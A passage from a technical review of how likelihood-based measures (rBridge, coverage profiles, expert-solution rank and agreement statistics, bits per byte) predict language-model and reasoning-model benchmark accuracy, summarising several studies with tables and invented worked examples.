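2. The small model reads the problem and the reasoning, and the software records the NLL of each token in the reasoning.
3. The software multiplies each token's NLL by a weight based on the probability that the frontier model gave to that token. The weights are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
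4. The researcher averages the weighted NLLs and fits a curve from this score to the large model's accuracy.

The two models may split text into different tokens. The software therefore assigns the frontier model's probabilities to individual letters and averages them within each of the small model's tokens.

The next table applies the weights to three words from an invented trace, treating each word as one token.

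| Token | Frontier model's probability | Weight | Small model's NLL | Weighted NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.60 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| multiply | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| 28 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.20 |

The small model is not penalized for failing to predict "So", where many other words would have worked as well. But a token can also have a low probability because it marks a real choice between methods. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found that models make pivotal decisions at a small number of tokens where they are uncertain. The rBridge weights would discount those tokens too, while keeping full weight on routine words that the frontier model predicts with confidence.

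Koh and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of text matters far more than the weights. They compared a one-billion-parameter model with versions of 13 and 32 billion parameters at 15 points during pretraining on the same data. They fitted curves to 12 of the points and predicted the other three, and repeated this until they had predicted every point. The table gives averages over up to six benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH500 and HumanEval.

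| Measure taken on the small model | R² for 13 billion | Prediction error for 13 billion, in points | R² for 32 billion | Prediction error for 32 billion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 19.8 |
| NLL of the benchmark's own answer or solution | 0.49 | 5.2 | 0.49 | 3.3 |
| NLL of the frontier model's reasoning, without weights | 0.87 | 1.46 | 0.82 | 1.54 |
| rBridge | 0.87 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 1.48 |

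Replacing the benchmark's text with the frontier model's reasoning produced nearly all the improvement. Koh and colleagues argue that the reasoning resembles the continuous prose of pretraining data, while many benchmark answers are short or oddly formatted. On five benchmarks, the small model's average NLL was 74.7% lower on the reasoning than on the benchmark's text. The weights helped somewhat more when the 13-billion-parameter model went through SFT before the test, reducing the average error from 1.55 to 1.30 points.

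These correlations come from successive checkpoints of models trained on the same data, so training time drives both the small model's score and the large model's accuracy. The R² values also measure fit on the same points used to choose the curves. The errors on the other points are more informative, though most of those points lie between others on the same trajectory.

Ranking datasets is a harder test because the amount of training no longer explains the differences. Koh and colleagues used models with 3.7 to 97.9 million parameters to compare 25 datasets in pairs and predict which of each pair would produce the better model with 1.2 billion parameters. rBridge ranked up to 80.8% of the pairs correctly. It matched the ranking accuracy of the alternatives, which included task accuracy and several measures based on the probabilities of the answer options, with 100 to 733 times less compute.

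That saving is large enough to make rBridge useful for discarding poor datasets early, even though it ranks one pair of datasets in five in the wrong order. Its relevance to long reasoning is less certain. The ranking test used only ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because the larger models' scores on harder tests such as MATH500 were too noisy to rank the datasets.

In a final experiment, Koh and colleagues fitted curves for a seven-billion-parameter model on one dataset and used them to predict the model's accuracy on another dataset.

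| Benchmark | Actual accuracy on the original dataset | Actual accuracy on the new dataset | rBridge prediction for the new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.5% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
| MATH500 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| ARC Challenge | 56.9% | 51.5% | 52.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 10.2% | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 60.4% | 44.6% | 54.3% |

rBridge ranked the two datasets correctly on all five benchmarks, while the unweighted reasoning NLL was wrong on MMLU-Pro. This difference means little, because both models' MMLU-Pro scores are close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. The GSM8K prediction is impressive, but an error of almost ten points on CommonsenseQA shows that a curve from one dataset can fail on another.

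### Answer likelihood when accuracy is near zero

Sileo and colleagues face the same problem when they compare training data for small models. Exact-match accuracy is close to zero in their smaller models, and multiple-choice accuracy stays near chance, moving by only one or two points. Their main measure is held-out answer NLL, which can detect small shifts in probability towards the right answer. Their largest model, SmolLM3-3B, is accurate enough for them to check whether lower NLL goes with higher scores.

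All versions of this model started from the same base and received the same number of updates. Most of the training data was a mixture of web text and instructions. In all but one version, computer-generated reasoning problems made up 20% of the tokens. These problems came from *Reasoning Core*, which has 50 problem generators, or from one of three other collections.

Training on the problems from *Reasoning Core* improved NLL on the reasoning tests and raised all four reported task scores. On DROP, which tests reading and arithmetic, the F1 score (overlap with the reference answer) rose from 33.1 to 41.7. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 47.8% on LogiQA, a logic test, and from 50.7% to 51.3% on ARC Challenge. The score on BBH, a collection of difficult tasks, rose from 43.6% to 45.3%. The DROP gain is large, and the other three are each slightly more than two standard errors across five training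 runs.

Two of the other collections show that this agreement isn't automatic.

| Added problems | Measure | DROP | LogiQA | ARC Challenge | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynLogic | Reduction in answer NLL | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| | Change in score, in points | −0.6 | +0.3 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Procedural Warmup | Reduction in answer NLL | −1.4% | 0.9% | −0.5% | 2.0% |
| | Change in score, in points | −1.8 | +0.9 | −1.6 | −1.3 |

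SynLogic improved NLL on all four tests, but scores fell on three of them. The drops on ARC Challenge and BBH exceed three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. With Procedural Warmup, NLL and score moved in the same direction on three of the four tests. Across both collections, they moved in the same direction in only half the cases, which is no better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the wrong options may have gained more probability than the right one.

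Larger NLL gains may be more reliable. On ARC Easy, for example, *Reasoning Core* reduced the NLL by 13.2% and SynLogic by only 1.8%. But even large gains may be unreliable on BBH. A selection of problems from Reasoning Gym reduced the BBH NLL by 23.4%, while the full Reasoning Gym collection lowered the BBH score by 2.9 points. These two BBH figures come from different sets of problems, so they suggest a conflict but don't establish one.

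After training on *Reasoning Core*, SmolLM3-3B received an average reward of 0.345 when it generated its own answers to the kinds of problems it had trained on. This shows that the model learned to solve some of the training tasks. It doesn't show that better held-out NLL led to better generated answers, because there is no matching score for the version trained without these problems, and the test doesn't cover new kinds of task.

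The measure may also have influenced the choice of training data. Sileo and colleagues tried training on the steps of correct algorithms for parsing and finding paths through graphs, but training on short answers gave lower NLL on BBH tasks set aside for development and on web text. A model that learns to write steps may need to write them before it answers well, so scoring answers immediately after the question could put it at a disadvantage. Ruling this out would require comparing accuracy after each model had written its reasoning.

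NLL rankings of individual training tasks also transferred better within a model family than between families. Two SmolLM2 models, with 135 and 360 million parameters, ranked 84% of pairs of *Reasoning Core* tasks in the same order. The smaller SmolLM2 model and OLMo-1B agreed on 67% of those pairs and on 35% of pairs of SynLogic tasks, which is worse than chance. A small model is therefore more reliable for predicting which tasks will help a larger model when both belong to the same family.

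### What RL needs from pretraining

RL can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes writes it. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that average loss is a poor measure of this and propose the coverage profile instead:

Cov_N = P[π_D(y|x) / π(y|x) ≥ N]

Here x is a problem, y is a response drawn from the training data's distribution π_D, and π is the model. The quantity is the share of responses that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the data distribution. Despite its name, it measures a lack of coverage, so lower is better. If the data contains good responses often enough, a low value means that about N attempts by the model will usually produce one.

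In the invented example below, each problem has one correct response, which has a probability of 1 in the data. Checkpoint A gives every correct response a probability of 0.05. Checkpoint B gives 95% of the correct responses a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Average NLL of the correct response | 3.0 | 1.0 |
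| Success in one attempt | 5% | 95% |
| Success in 100 attempts | 99.4% | 95.0% |
| Cov_100 | 0 | 5% |

B has the better NLL and is far better with a single attempt, but A is better with 100 attempts because B has almost no chance of solving 5% of the problems. The average NLL combines all the log-probabilities into one number, while coverage depends on how many of them are too low for success to be likely within the available number of attempts.

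Chen and colleagues prove a bound that connects loss to coverage. Cov_N is at most KL / ln(N/e), where KL is the model's divergence from the data over a whole response. Based on this bound, reducing the failure rate to ε would take about e^(KL/ε) attempts, a number that quickly becomes too large to be useful as responses get longer. If the model's NLL is only 0.05 per token above the minimum, the KL for a 300-token solution is 15, and a failure rate of 10% would require about e¹⁵⁰, or 10⁶⁵, attempts.

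However, their main theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, training on NLL produces good coverage even when the total KL is large, and this guarantee can hold without weakening as responses get longer. Suppose, for example, that one response in 1,000 is of a rare kind that is absent from the training data. A simple model fitted by maximum likelihood may give that kind zero probability, which makes the expected NLL infinite, but the model still covers the other 99.9% of responses.

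Chen and colleagues tested these ideas by training Transformers to find paths through graphs, a task where they knew the true distribution. The final KL grew in proportion to response length, but coverage did not depend on length. In another run, the KL kept falling while coverage got worse. Coverage predicted pass@N better than KL did when N was large, and about equally well when N was small.

Researchers can't calculate coverage for ordinary pretraining data because they don't know its true distribution. The paper therefore proposes a tournament between checkpoints. For each checkpoint, the tournament measures the share of held-out responses to which a rival gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its largest such share against any rival, and the lowest score wins. In the example, A wins at N = 100, but B wins at N = 10, so the right choice depends on how many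 attempts the model will get.

The theory is strongest when a reliable checker picks the best of N responses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum conditions for successful RL are unknown. Their definition of coverage applies to whole responses, so a model can have poor coverage of the training data's reasoning but still reach the right answers in other ways. Where this is possible, they suggest measuring coverage of the answer alone.

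*Diversity or Precision?* tests the link with RL more directly by changing the pretraining loss. Wu and colleagues treat ordinary next-token training as RL in which the model receives a reward of 1/p for sampling the true token, where p is its probability, and nothing for any other token. They then change the reward for the true token to

(1/p)^((1 − p)^β)

With β = 0, this is ordinary cross-entropy training. A negative β increases the reward and makes the model concentrate more probability on its preferred tokens. A positive β does the opposite. At p = 0.5, β = −0.25 makes the update for the true token 14% larger, while β = 0.5 makes it 18% smaller. Two other versions keep β at 0, with one penalizing wrong tokens outside the model's top 100 and the other rewarding wrong tokens within it.

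The models were pretrained on 500 billion tokens, then on another 100 billion with more reasoning content, before RL on mathematics. During pretraining, all versions reached similar perplexities but differed in how widely they spread their probability. Perplexity alone would therefore have given a developer little basis for choosing among them.

Wu and colleagues conclude that concentrated models are a better starting point for RL, but their results for the 4-billion-parameter model do not clearly support this. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests after 1,000 steps of RL, with 128 responses per problem.

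| Pretraining loss | Average accuracy | Accuracy by majority vote | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.5% | 28.3% | 51.0% |
| More concentrated (β = −0.25) | 21.3% | 28.8% | 50.4% |
| Less concentrated (β = 0.5) | 21.4% | 27.9% | 50.1% |
| Penalty outside the top 100 | 21.3% | 27.8% | 51.2% |
| Reward within the top 100 | 21.2% | 28.0% | 50.3% |

The four altered losses, including the two with opposite values of β, give almost the same average accuracy. All four give slightly higher accuracy than the ordinary loss, but differences this small could come from variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues report a clearer advantage for the penalty in a larger, 10-billion-parameter model. They also found that a positive β made the model's output lose variety quickly at the start of RL and made its responses much shorter.

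The evidence from before RL is somewhat better. In a model with 20 billion parameters, β = −0.25 gave a pass@64 of 85.9% on MATH500, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary loss and 80.8% for β = 0.5. Rewarding plausible alternatives within the top 100 also gave 84.2%, so concentrating probability is not the only change that can help.

In both papers, average loss leaves out something important for later training. Coverage requires a model to keep rare solutions possible, while *Diversity or Precision?* favours concentrating probability. These aims can be compatible, because moving probability away from useless tokens can improve coverage. For example, if a model raises its probability for each token of a 300-token solution from 0.99 to 0.995, its chance of writing the whole solution rises from 5% to 22%. Concentration makes coverage worse when it moves probability away from a rare but necessary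 step.

The higher pass@64 of the concentrated 20-billion-parameter model fits this explanation, but Wu and colleagues did not measure coverage, and Chen and colleagues did not test their checkpoints with RL. Researchers could test whether coverage predicts accuracy after RL better than perplexity does by running the tournament on the differently pretrained models before RL, then comparing its selections with the models' accuracy afterwards.

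## Comparisons across finished reasoning models

Released models are harder to compare than versions of one training recipe because they differ in size, training data, tokenizer and post-training all at once. Patel and colleagues tested 18 reasoning models and found that neither plain-text NLL nor expert-trace NLL ranked them well, while other statistics from the same expert solutions did much better. A larger study of ordinary language models found that perplexity predicts task scores once every model has had the same training for the task, so part of the mismatch comes from differences in task training.

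### Eighteen models and six benchmarks

The models have between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters and come from six base families.

| Base family | Post-training | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Qwen's own | 7 |
| Qwen3 | Nemotron-Cascade | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 3 |
| Llama 3 | Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 2 |
| Ministral | Ministral's own | 2 |
| OLMo 3 | OLMo's own | 1 |
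| SmolLM3 | SmolLM's own | 1 |

The benchmarks are two mathematics contests (AIME 2025 and HMMT), olympiad programming problems from USACO, the science questions in GPQA, and parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The models could write up to 28,000 tokens per problem, and each accuracy is an average over five runs. Three open models, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B, supplied the expert solutions. Patel and colleagues also kept solutions with wrong answers, because real experts make mistakes too.

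Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, measured how well each proxy ordered the models. Plain-text NLL on web pages averaged 0.36 over the six benchmarks. The rBridge score, a form of expert-trace NLL that gives more weight to tokens the expert was confident about, averaged 0.33. On MMLU-Pro, the only benchmark with a published figure for unweighted expert-trace NLL, ρ was 0.27 for that measure, 0.33 for rBridge and 0.52 for plain-text NLL. Scoring expert solutions did not improve the ranking of these finished models, although it had greatly improved forecasts within one training recipe.

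Post-training is a likely cause, since it made the Qwen3 models much worse at predicting ordinary text. If some post-training recipes raise NLL more than others, the ranking will partly reflect differences in recipe as well as ability.

### Rank, agreement and uncertainty

At each position in an expert's solution, NLL uses only the probability of the token that the expert wrote. Patel and colleagues also use the model's probabilities for the other tokens, through these statistics:

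- The rank of the expert's token among all tokens, ordered by the model's probabilities, and the reciprocal of that rank.
- Top-k agreement, which is 1 if the expert's token is among the model's k most probable tokens and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, 2, 3 and 5.
- Entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.
- The margin between the probability of the model's favourite token and that of the expert's token.
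- Wrong-confidence, which is the probability of the model's favourite token when that differs from the expert's, and 0 when they match.

One model can be better by NLL and another by rank. In this invented example, the expert's next word is "divide", and each word is one token.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "divide" | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the likeliest other word | 0.60 ("multiply") | 0.10 ("subtract") |
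| NLL | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Rank of "divide" | 2 | 1 |
| Top-1 agreement | 0 | 1 |
| Margin | 0.30 | 0 |
| Wrong-confidence | 0.60 | 0 |

Model A has the better NLL, but with greedy decoding it would output "multiply", while Model B would output the correct word, "divide". With random sampling at temperature 1, Model A would output "divide" more often than Model B, so the correct word's rank is not always a better guide than its probability.

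Reasoning models can differ greatly in confidence depending on the reward used in training. The rank of the expert's token has an advantage over NLL for comparing them because it does not change with temperature. Top-k agreement also limits the effect of any one token, since a miss counts the same whether the expert's token had a probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion.

Averaging each statistic over only the last 1,000 tokens worked better than averaging over the whole solution. The tokens can be weighted in eight ways. One weighting treats all tokens equally. Each of the other seven gives more weight to tokens that are common in the expert solutions, tokens that are rare in them, tokens to which the model assigns high or low probability, tokens where the model is certain or uncertain, or tokens whose NLL is close to the average. Combining ten statistics with eight weightings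 gives 80 proxies, all computed in a single pass through the network.

When Patel and colleagues searched for the best single proxy, they most often selected top-1 agreement with extra weight on rare tokens (32% of selections). The version without weights accounted for 16%. They suggest that most models predict common words well, so rare tokens, such as technical terms and key numbers, reveal more about ability. But the weight is one minus the token's frequency. If frequency means a token's share of the text, a word that makes up 5% of all tokens gets a weight of 0.95, and a very rare one gets almost 1. The weights would then make little difference, and the proxy's success would come mainly from top-1 agreement.

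### How well the fitted proxies rank the models

People use a proxy when they have no scores for the target benchmark, so it has to work on benchmarks that were not used to choose it. Patel and colleagues fitted each proxy to the scores of a random 60% of the models on four benchmarks, then tested it on the other two. They repeated this for all 15 possible pairs of test benchmarks and for 20 random samples of models.

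The simplest method selects one of the 80 proxies. Another selects three and adds them using fitted weights. The third, a linear ranking model, fits a weight for each of the 80 so that the better model in each pair tends to get the higher total.

| Proxy | Average ρ | AIME | HMMT | GPQA | USACO | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text NLL | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
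| rBridge | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| One statistic | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Three statistics | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| All 80 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The comparison is uneven because the last three proxies were learned from benchmark scores and the two likelihood baselines were not. One published result helps correct for this. Patel and colleagues used every score to pick the best of 80 candidate proxies, and it averaged only 0.62. The candidates include expert-trace NLL with each of the eight weightings, so none of those versions could have averaged more than 0.62. Most of the remaining improvement came from combining statistics.

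A fitted combination of likelihoods might do just as well. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) measured the log-likelihood of 10,000 short texts under about 1,000 models, then fitted a regression to predict benchmark scores from these values. On models left out of the fitting, the predicted scores had rank correlations from 0.90 on GSM8K to 0.98 on ARC Challenge. The regression used only which texts a model predicted relatively well or badly, not its average log-likelihood, so a list of likelihoods can contain far more information than their average. But many of the models were fine-tuned versions of the same base, and the paper warns that having related models in both the fitting and test sets may make prediction easier. The regression could identify a model's family from its likelihoods and predict that family's usual scores.

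The same problem affects the test of reasoning models. Each fit used about 11 of the 18 models, but the correlations cover all 18. New benchmarks are also only a partly independent test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two earlier analyses in which scores on different benchmarks rose and fell together, and one dominant factor was strongly related to model size. So a formula that reproduces the order of 11 models on four benchmarks will probably order them fairly well on two more.

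When fitted on only half the models and three benchmarks, the 80-statistic proxy still averaged 0.74. This is encouraging because the ranking also included the half left out of the fitting. When fitted on only one benchmark, the three-statistic proxy fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models were used. The most useful check would be to test a fitted formula on a new set of models from families not used in the fitting, but nobody has done this yet.

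The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 18 models. On a single benchmark, a correlation of 0.36 among 18 independent models has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.7, and a correlation of 0.81 has one of about 0.5 to 0.9. Related models give less information than independent ones, and 12 of these 18 are built on Qwen models. One of the three experts is also a Qwen model, so some candidates may match its wording because they had similar training.

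The results are good evidence that expert solutions contain information about ability that average NLL misses, but weaker evidence for any particular formula. The best combination of three statistics gives a negative coefficient to top-5 agreement on common tokens, so a model scores lower for agreeing with the expert on those tokens. Patel and colleagues explain this as a correction for agreement on easy tokens, but because the search covered 82,160 possible combinations, the coefficient could also reflect a pattern specific to these 18 models.

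### The same statistics within one recipe

The penalised statistic, top-5 agreement with extra weight on common tokens, was the best proxy when tiny models were used to predict which of two datasets would produce the better billion-parameter model. Patel and colleagues tested this on the 25 datasets from *DataDecide*, using expert solutions written by Llama-3.3-70B. With about one hundred-thousandth of the large model's training compute, the statistic ranked more than 85% of dataset pairs correctly. Using the small models' own benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute to reach a similar result. The statistic also did better than rBridge at almost every budget.

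This comparison is better controlled than the one across families because only the data and the size of the small models change. But the published figure is for the best of the 80 proxies, and a developer would have to choose a proxy before knowing the result. The ten target benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that don't need long reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for choosing a reasoning model's data.

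Patel and colleagues also tried to forecast OLMo-3-7B's accuracy late in pretraining. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps and predicted accuracy at 1.4 million steps on the same ten benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose the proxy whose early values best predicted its later ones.

| Predictor | Average error, in percentage points | Benchmarks with the smallest error |
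|---|---|---|
| Expert-solution proxy | 2.4 | 5 |
| Plain-text NLL | 5.9 | 3 |
| Training compute | 5.5 | 2 |

The proxy was more accurate on average, but not on every benchmark. Its error was 0.1 points on MMLU and 6.9 on OpenBookQA, where the forecast from compute was almost exact. On ARC Easy, plain-text NLL was off by 0.1 points and the proxy by 4.9.

During the reasoning model's post-training, Patel and colleagues forecast the proxies themselves from step 22,000 to step 40,000. The average error was about 4% of each proxy's range on four benchmarks and 11% on AIME. Across the checkpoints, the chosen proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with accuracy, but this may partly be because both usually improve as training continues.

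### Giving every model the same preparation

Two models with similar underlying ability can score differently on a test because one has practised that type of question. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this difference in practice by giving 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The original models have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters and include base and instruction-tuned versions.

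To measure perplexity, Zhang and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles, StackExchange questions and arXiv abstracts from 2025, after all the models had been released. They measured perplexity in bits per byte and compared models before and after training on each kind of text. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Without ties, two rankings with a τ of 0.48 agree on 74% of pairs, and two with a τ of 0.74 agree on 87%.

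| Rankings compared | Models as released | After the same training |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark and another | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity and one benchmark | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Average perplexity and average benchmark score | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Perplexity and GSM8K | 0.31–0.32 | 0.66–0.74 |

GSM8K is one of only two benchmarks in the study where models write out their answers, so it is the closest to a reasoning test. After training, perplexity predicted a model's rank on a benchmark about as well as another benchmark did.

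Perplexity before any extra training also predicted benchmark scores after it, with an average τ of 0.78 for base models. Where these models' perplexities and scores agreed poorly before that training, the cause was mainly the scores, which depended on how much each model had already trained on similar tasks. For instruction-tuned models, τ was only 0.51. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which can distort both measures because it tends to improve benchmark scores while making general text less predictable to the model.

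Controlled experiments confirm that training on a benchmark's tasks raises a model's score. *LeakScale* (2026) trained versions of models with and without the exact benchmark tasks, keeping the rest of the training the same. The gains from exposure ranged from 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points across two model families and two kinds of task, which could easily reverse the ranking of two similar models. A survey of released models cannot measure the effect this way, because developers seldom disclose everything their models trained on.

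Part of the agreement after training comes from model size, since the largest model in the study has 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the agreement between benchmarks after training fell from 0.76 to between 0.28 and 0.70, depending on the size group. They don't report the same check for perplexity, but its agreement with the benchmarks would probably fall too. Even with equal preparation, perplexity is not a precise way to choose between similar models. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), a small set of models with 16 million parameters had clearly different perplexities, but after fine-tuning they all scored between 50.0 and 53.1 on GLUE, a collection of language tests.

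### Equal preparation for reasoning models

None of the 61 models had been trained by its developers to write long reasoning traces. For models that had, it is less clear what equal preparation means. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same base model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its MATH500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

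One proposal is to give every model additional RL before comparing them. Each model first trains on one problem with a known answer, mainly to learn the format. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without the answers, and is rewarded for responses that agree with the majority of its attempts. In published scores, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reasoning training averaged 27 percentage points above the base model. After the additional RL, the gap almost disappeared, except that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent lead.

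Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task. But the preparation they used is a form of reasoning training, so it may have taught the base model what the other versions had already learned. Accuracy was nearly as high on questions held out from the RL, so memorization is an unlikely explanation, but better reasoning is still possible. They did not measure likelihood, so it is unknown whether equal preparation would improve the 0.36 correlation for the 18 reasoning models.

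The choice of comparison depends on what the user plans to do. Someone who will use a model as released needs to know its current accuracy, including any benefit from practice. A developer who plans to train it further cares more about scores after equal preparation. The proxies of Patel and colleagues learned from the scores of models as released, so they may predict how well prepared a model is as well as how well it can reason.

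### When model families hide the relationship

Negative log-likelihood can work perfectly as a proxy within each model family and still fail when a researcher pools the families. For example, the developer of a hypothetical family Y might use heavier post-training, which raises accuracy but lowers the probability the models assign to ordinary text.

| Model | Plain-text NLL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
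| X, 4 billion parameters | 2.6 | 40% |
| X, 8 billion | 2.5 | 50% |
| X, 14 billion | 2.4 | 60% |
| Y, 4 billion | 2.9 | 55% |
| Y, 8 billion | 2.8 | 65% |
| Y, 14 billion | 2.7 | 75% |

Within each family, the model with the lower NLL is always more accurate, but across all six models, the rank correlation between lower NLL and higher accuracy is −0.26. Conversely, one family can be better on both measures even though NLL does not predict which of its models are more accurate. A single correlation for a mixed set of models cannot distinguish these cases.

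Training data can have a similar effect. The 10,000 texts in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* came from the Pile, a public training dataset. Models trained on the Pile gave these texts a high likelihood but had comparatively low benchmark scores. Measurement errors can also vary by model family. Standard software gave Gemma-7B a score of 4.78 bits per byte on Wikipedia, far worse than the 1.07 of a Pythia model with less than a twentieth of its parameters. When splitting long texts, the software had left out a start marker that Gemma needs, so Zhang and colleagues excluded Gemma from the perplexity comparison.

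*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) treats the base model as a common cause of scores on different benchmarks and controls for it before looking for causal links between abilities. This control is hard to apply to the 18 reasoning models because five of the six families appear with only one kind of post-training, and the tokenizer and pretraining data usually change with the family. The closest matches are the Qwen3 and Nemotron-Cascade models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, which share a base family at each size but differ in post-training. These two pairs could provide a counterexample, but they are too few to estimate how much post-training changes the relationship between likelihood and accuracy.

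## Measuring and reporting likelihood for a reasoning model

The number of traces used to measure likelihood can reverse a ranking of the same models. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained some copies of Llama and Qwen with JEPO, the reward that scores a group of traces together, and other copies to answer directly. The JEPO copies had worse answer NLL than the direct-answer copies in all four comparisons when measured with one trace per problem, but better answer NLL in all four when measured with 32.

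| Average NLL per token | JEPO, 1 trace | JEPO, 32 traces | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 1.23 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 1.73 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

### Choosing the traces

The 32-trace figures are closer to the true NLL because a single trace overstates it. The researcher should use the same number of traces for both models and average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. If the NLL is still falling noticeably between 16 and 32 traces, the 32-trace value is only an upper bound.

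Scoring the answer directly after the question, without a trace, also helps. Suppose the NLL with a trace falls from 1.70 to 1.25 during training, and the NLL without one falls from 1.50 to 1.30. Of the 0.45 fall with a trace, 0.20 also appears without one, so that part may come from learning the answer format. The trace makes the answer harder to predict before training (1.70 against 1.50) and slightly easier afterwards (1.25 against 1.30). However, a model trained always to reason may do badly without a trace partly because the prompt is unfamiliar.

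### Where the trace ends and the answer begins

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ask the model to put its answer between opening and closing tags. A tokenizer may merge the last character of the opening tag with the start of the answer, so cutting the trace right after the tag could split a token. They therefore cut it just before the tag's last character, where both models' tokenizers always place a token boundary.

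Including the closing tag in the scored text can also change the NLL substantially. If the reference answer is 3 and the model is about to write 3/4, it may give "3" a probability of 0.95 but stop there only 5% of the time. Scoring "3" alone gives an NLL of 0.05, while scoring "3" and the closing tag gives about 3.0. Some traces also reach the length limit before any answer begins, so the researcher has to insert the opening tag. Researchers should report the share of these traces, because training could lower the NLL just by making traces shorter.

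For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, split the NLL of the correct answer into three costs:

- The format cost is minus the logarithm of the total probability on the listed options.
- The decision cost is minus the logarithm of the right option's share of that total.
- The rendering cost covers the choice among different ways of writing the right option. It is zero if only one string counts.

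Suppose the options have a total probability of 0.2, of which the right one has 0.12. The NLL of the right option is 2.12, the sum of a format term, −ln 0.2 = 1.61, and a decision term, −ln(0.12/0.2) = 0.51. If training raises the total to 0.9 and the right option to 0.54, the NLL falls to 0.62, but the decision term is still 0.51. Accuracy depends only on how the model divides its probability among the options, so it need not change. The NLL can't be split exactly for free-form answers, because too many strings could express the same answer.

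### Averages and units

Kwiatkowski and colleagues distinguish two averages. One divides the total NLL of all answers by their total number of tokens, so long answers count for more. The other averages within each answer and then across answers, so every answer counts equally. The two averages can rank two models differently, as in this invented example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of a one-token answer | 3.0 | 1.0 |
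| Total NLL of a nine-token answer | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Average over all ten tokens | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Average of the two answers' own averages | 1.60 | 0.75 |

Neither average gives the chance of producing a whole answer, which depends on the total NLL.

When tokenizers differ, researchers usually convert NLL to bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as the average NLL per token, divided by ln 2 and multiplied by the number of tokens per byte. This kind of conversion can make a gain look much smaller. In *Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026), a new tokenizer lowered validation perplexity by 13.2% but bits per character by only 1.0%. Most of the difference arises because perplexity is the exponential of the NLL per token, which fell by only 2.5%. The new tokenizer also produced 1.5% more tokens, which offset over half of that reduction.

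Bits per byte also depends on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo considered untrained models that give every token the same probability. Two such models, using different released tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text. They also examined 85 trained networks that differed mainly in their tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and task score ranged from 0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on GSM8K. Noise in the task scores probably weakened these correlations, but the grammar test had the least noise and the weakest correlation. Comparing a model before and after training avoids the problem because the tokenizer stays the same.

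### Text the model may have seen

Training can make a model more likely to recall answers from its pretraining data. If the NLL on 15% of the problems falls from 2.0 to 0.05 through recall and stays at 2.0 on the rest, the average falls by about 15%. The safest test data is text published after the model's release, which Zhang and colleagues used for their perplexity comparison. For older benchmarks, a researcher can give the model the first part of each problem and check whether it completes the rest word for word. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the answer is new to the model than a later publication date would be, since a model may have memorized an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

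### Rescaling the temperature

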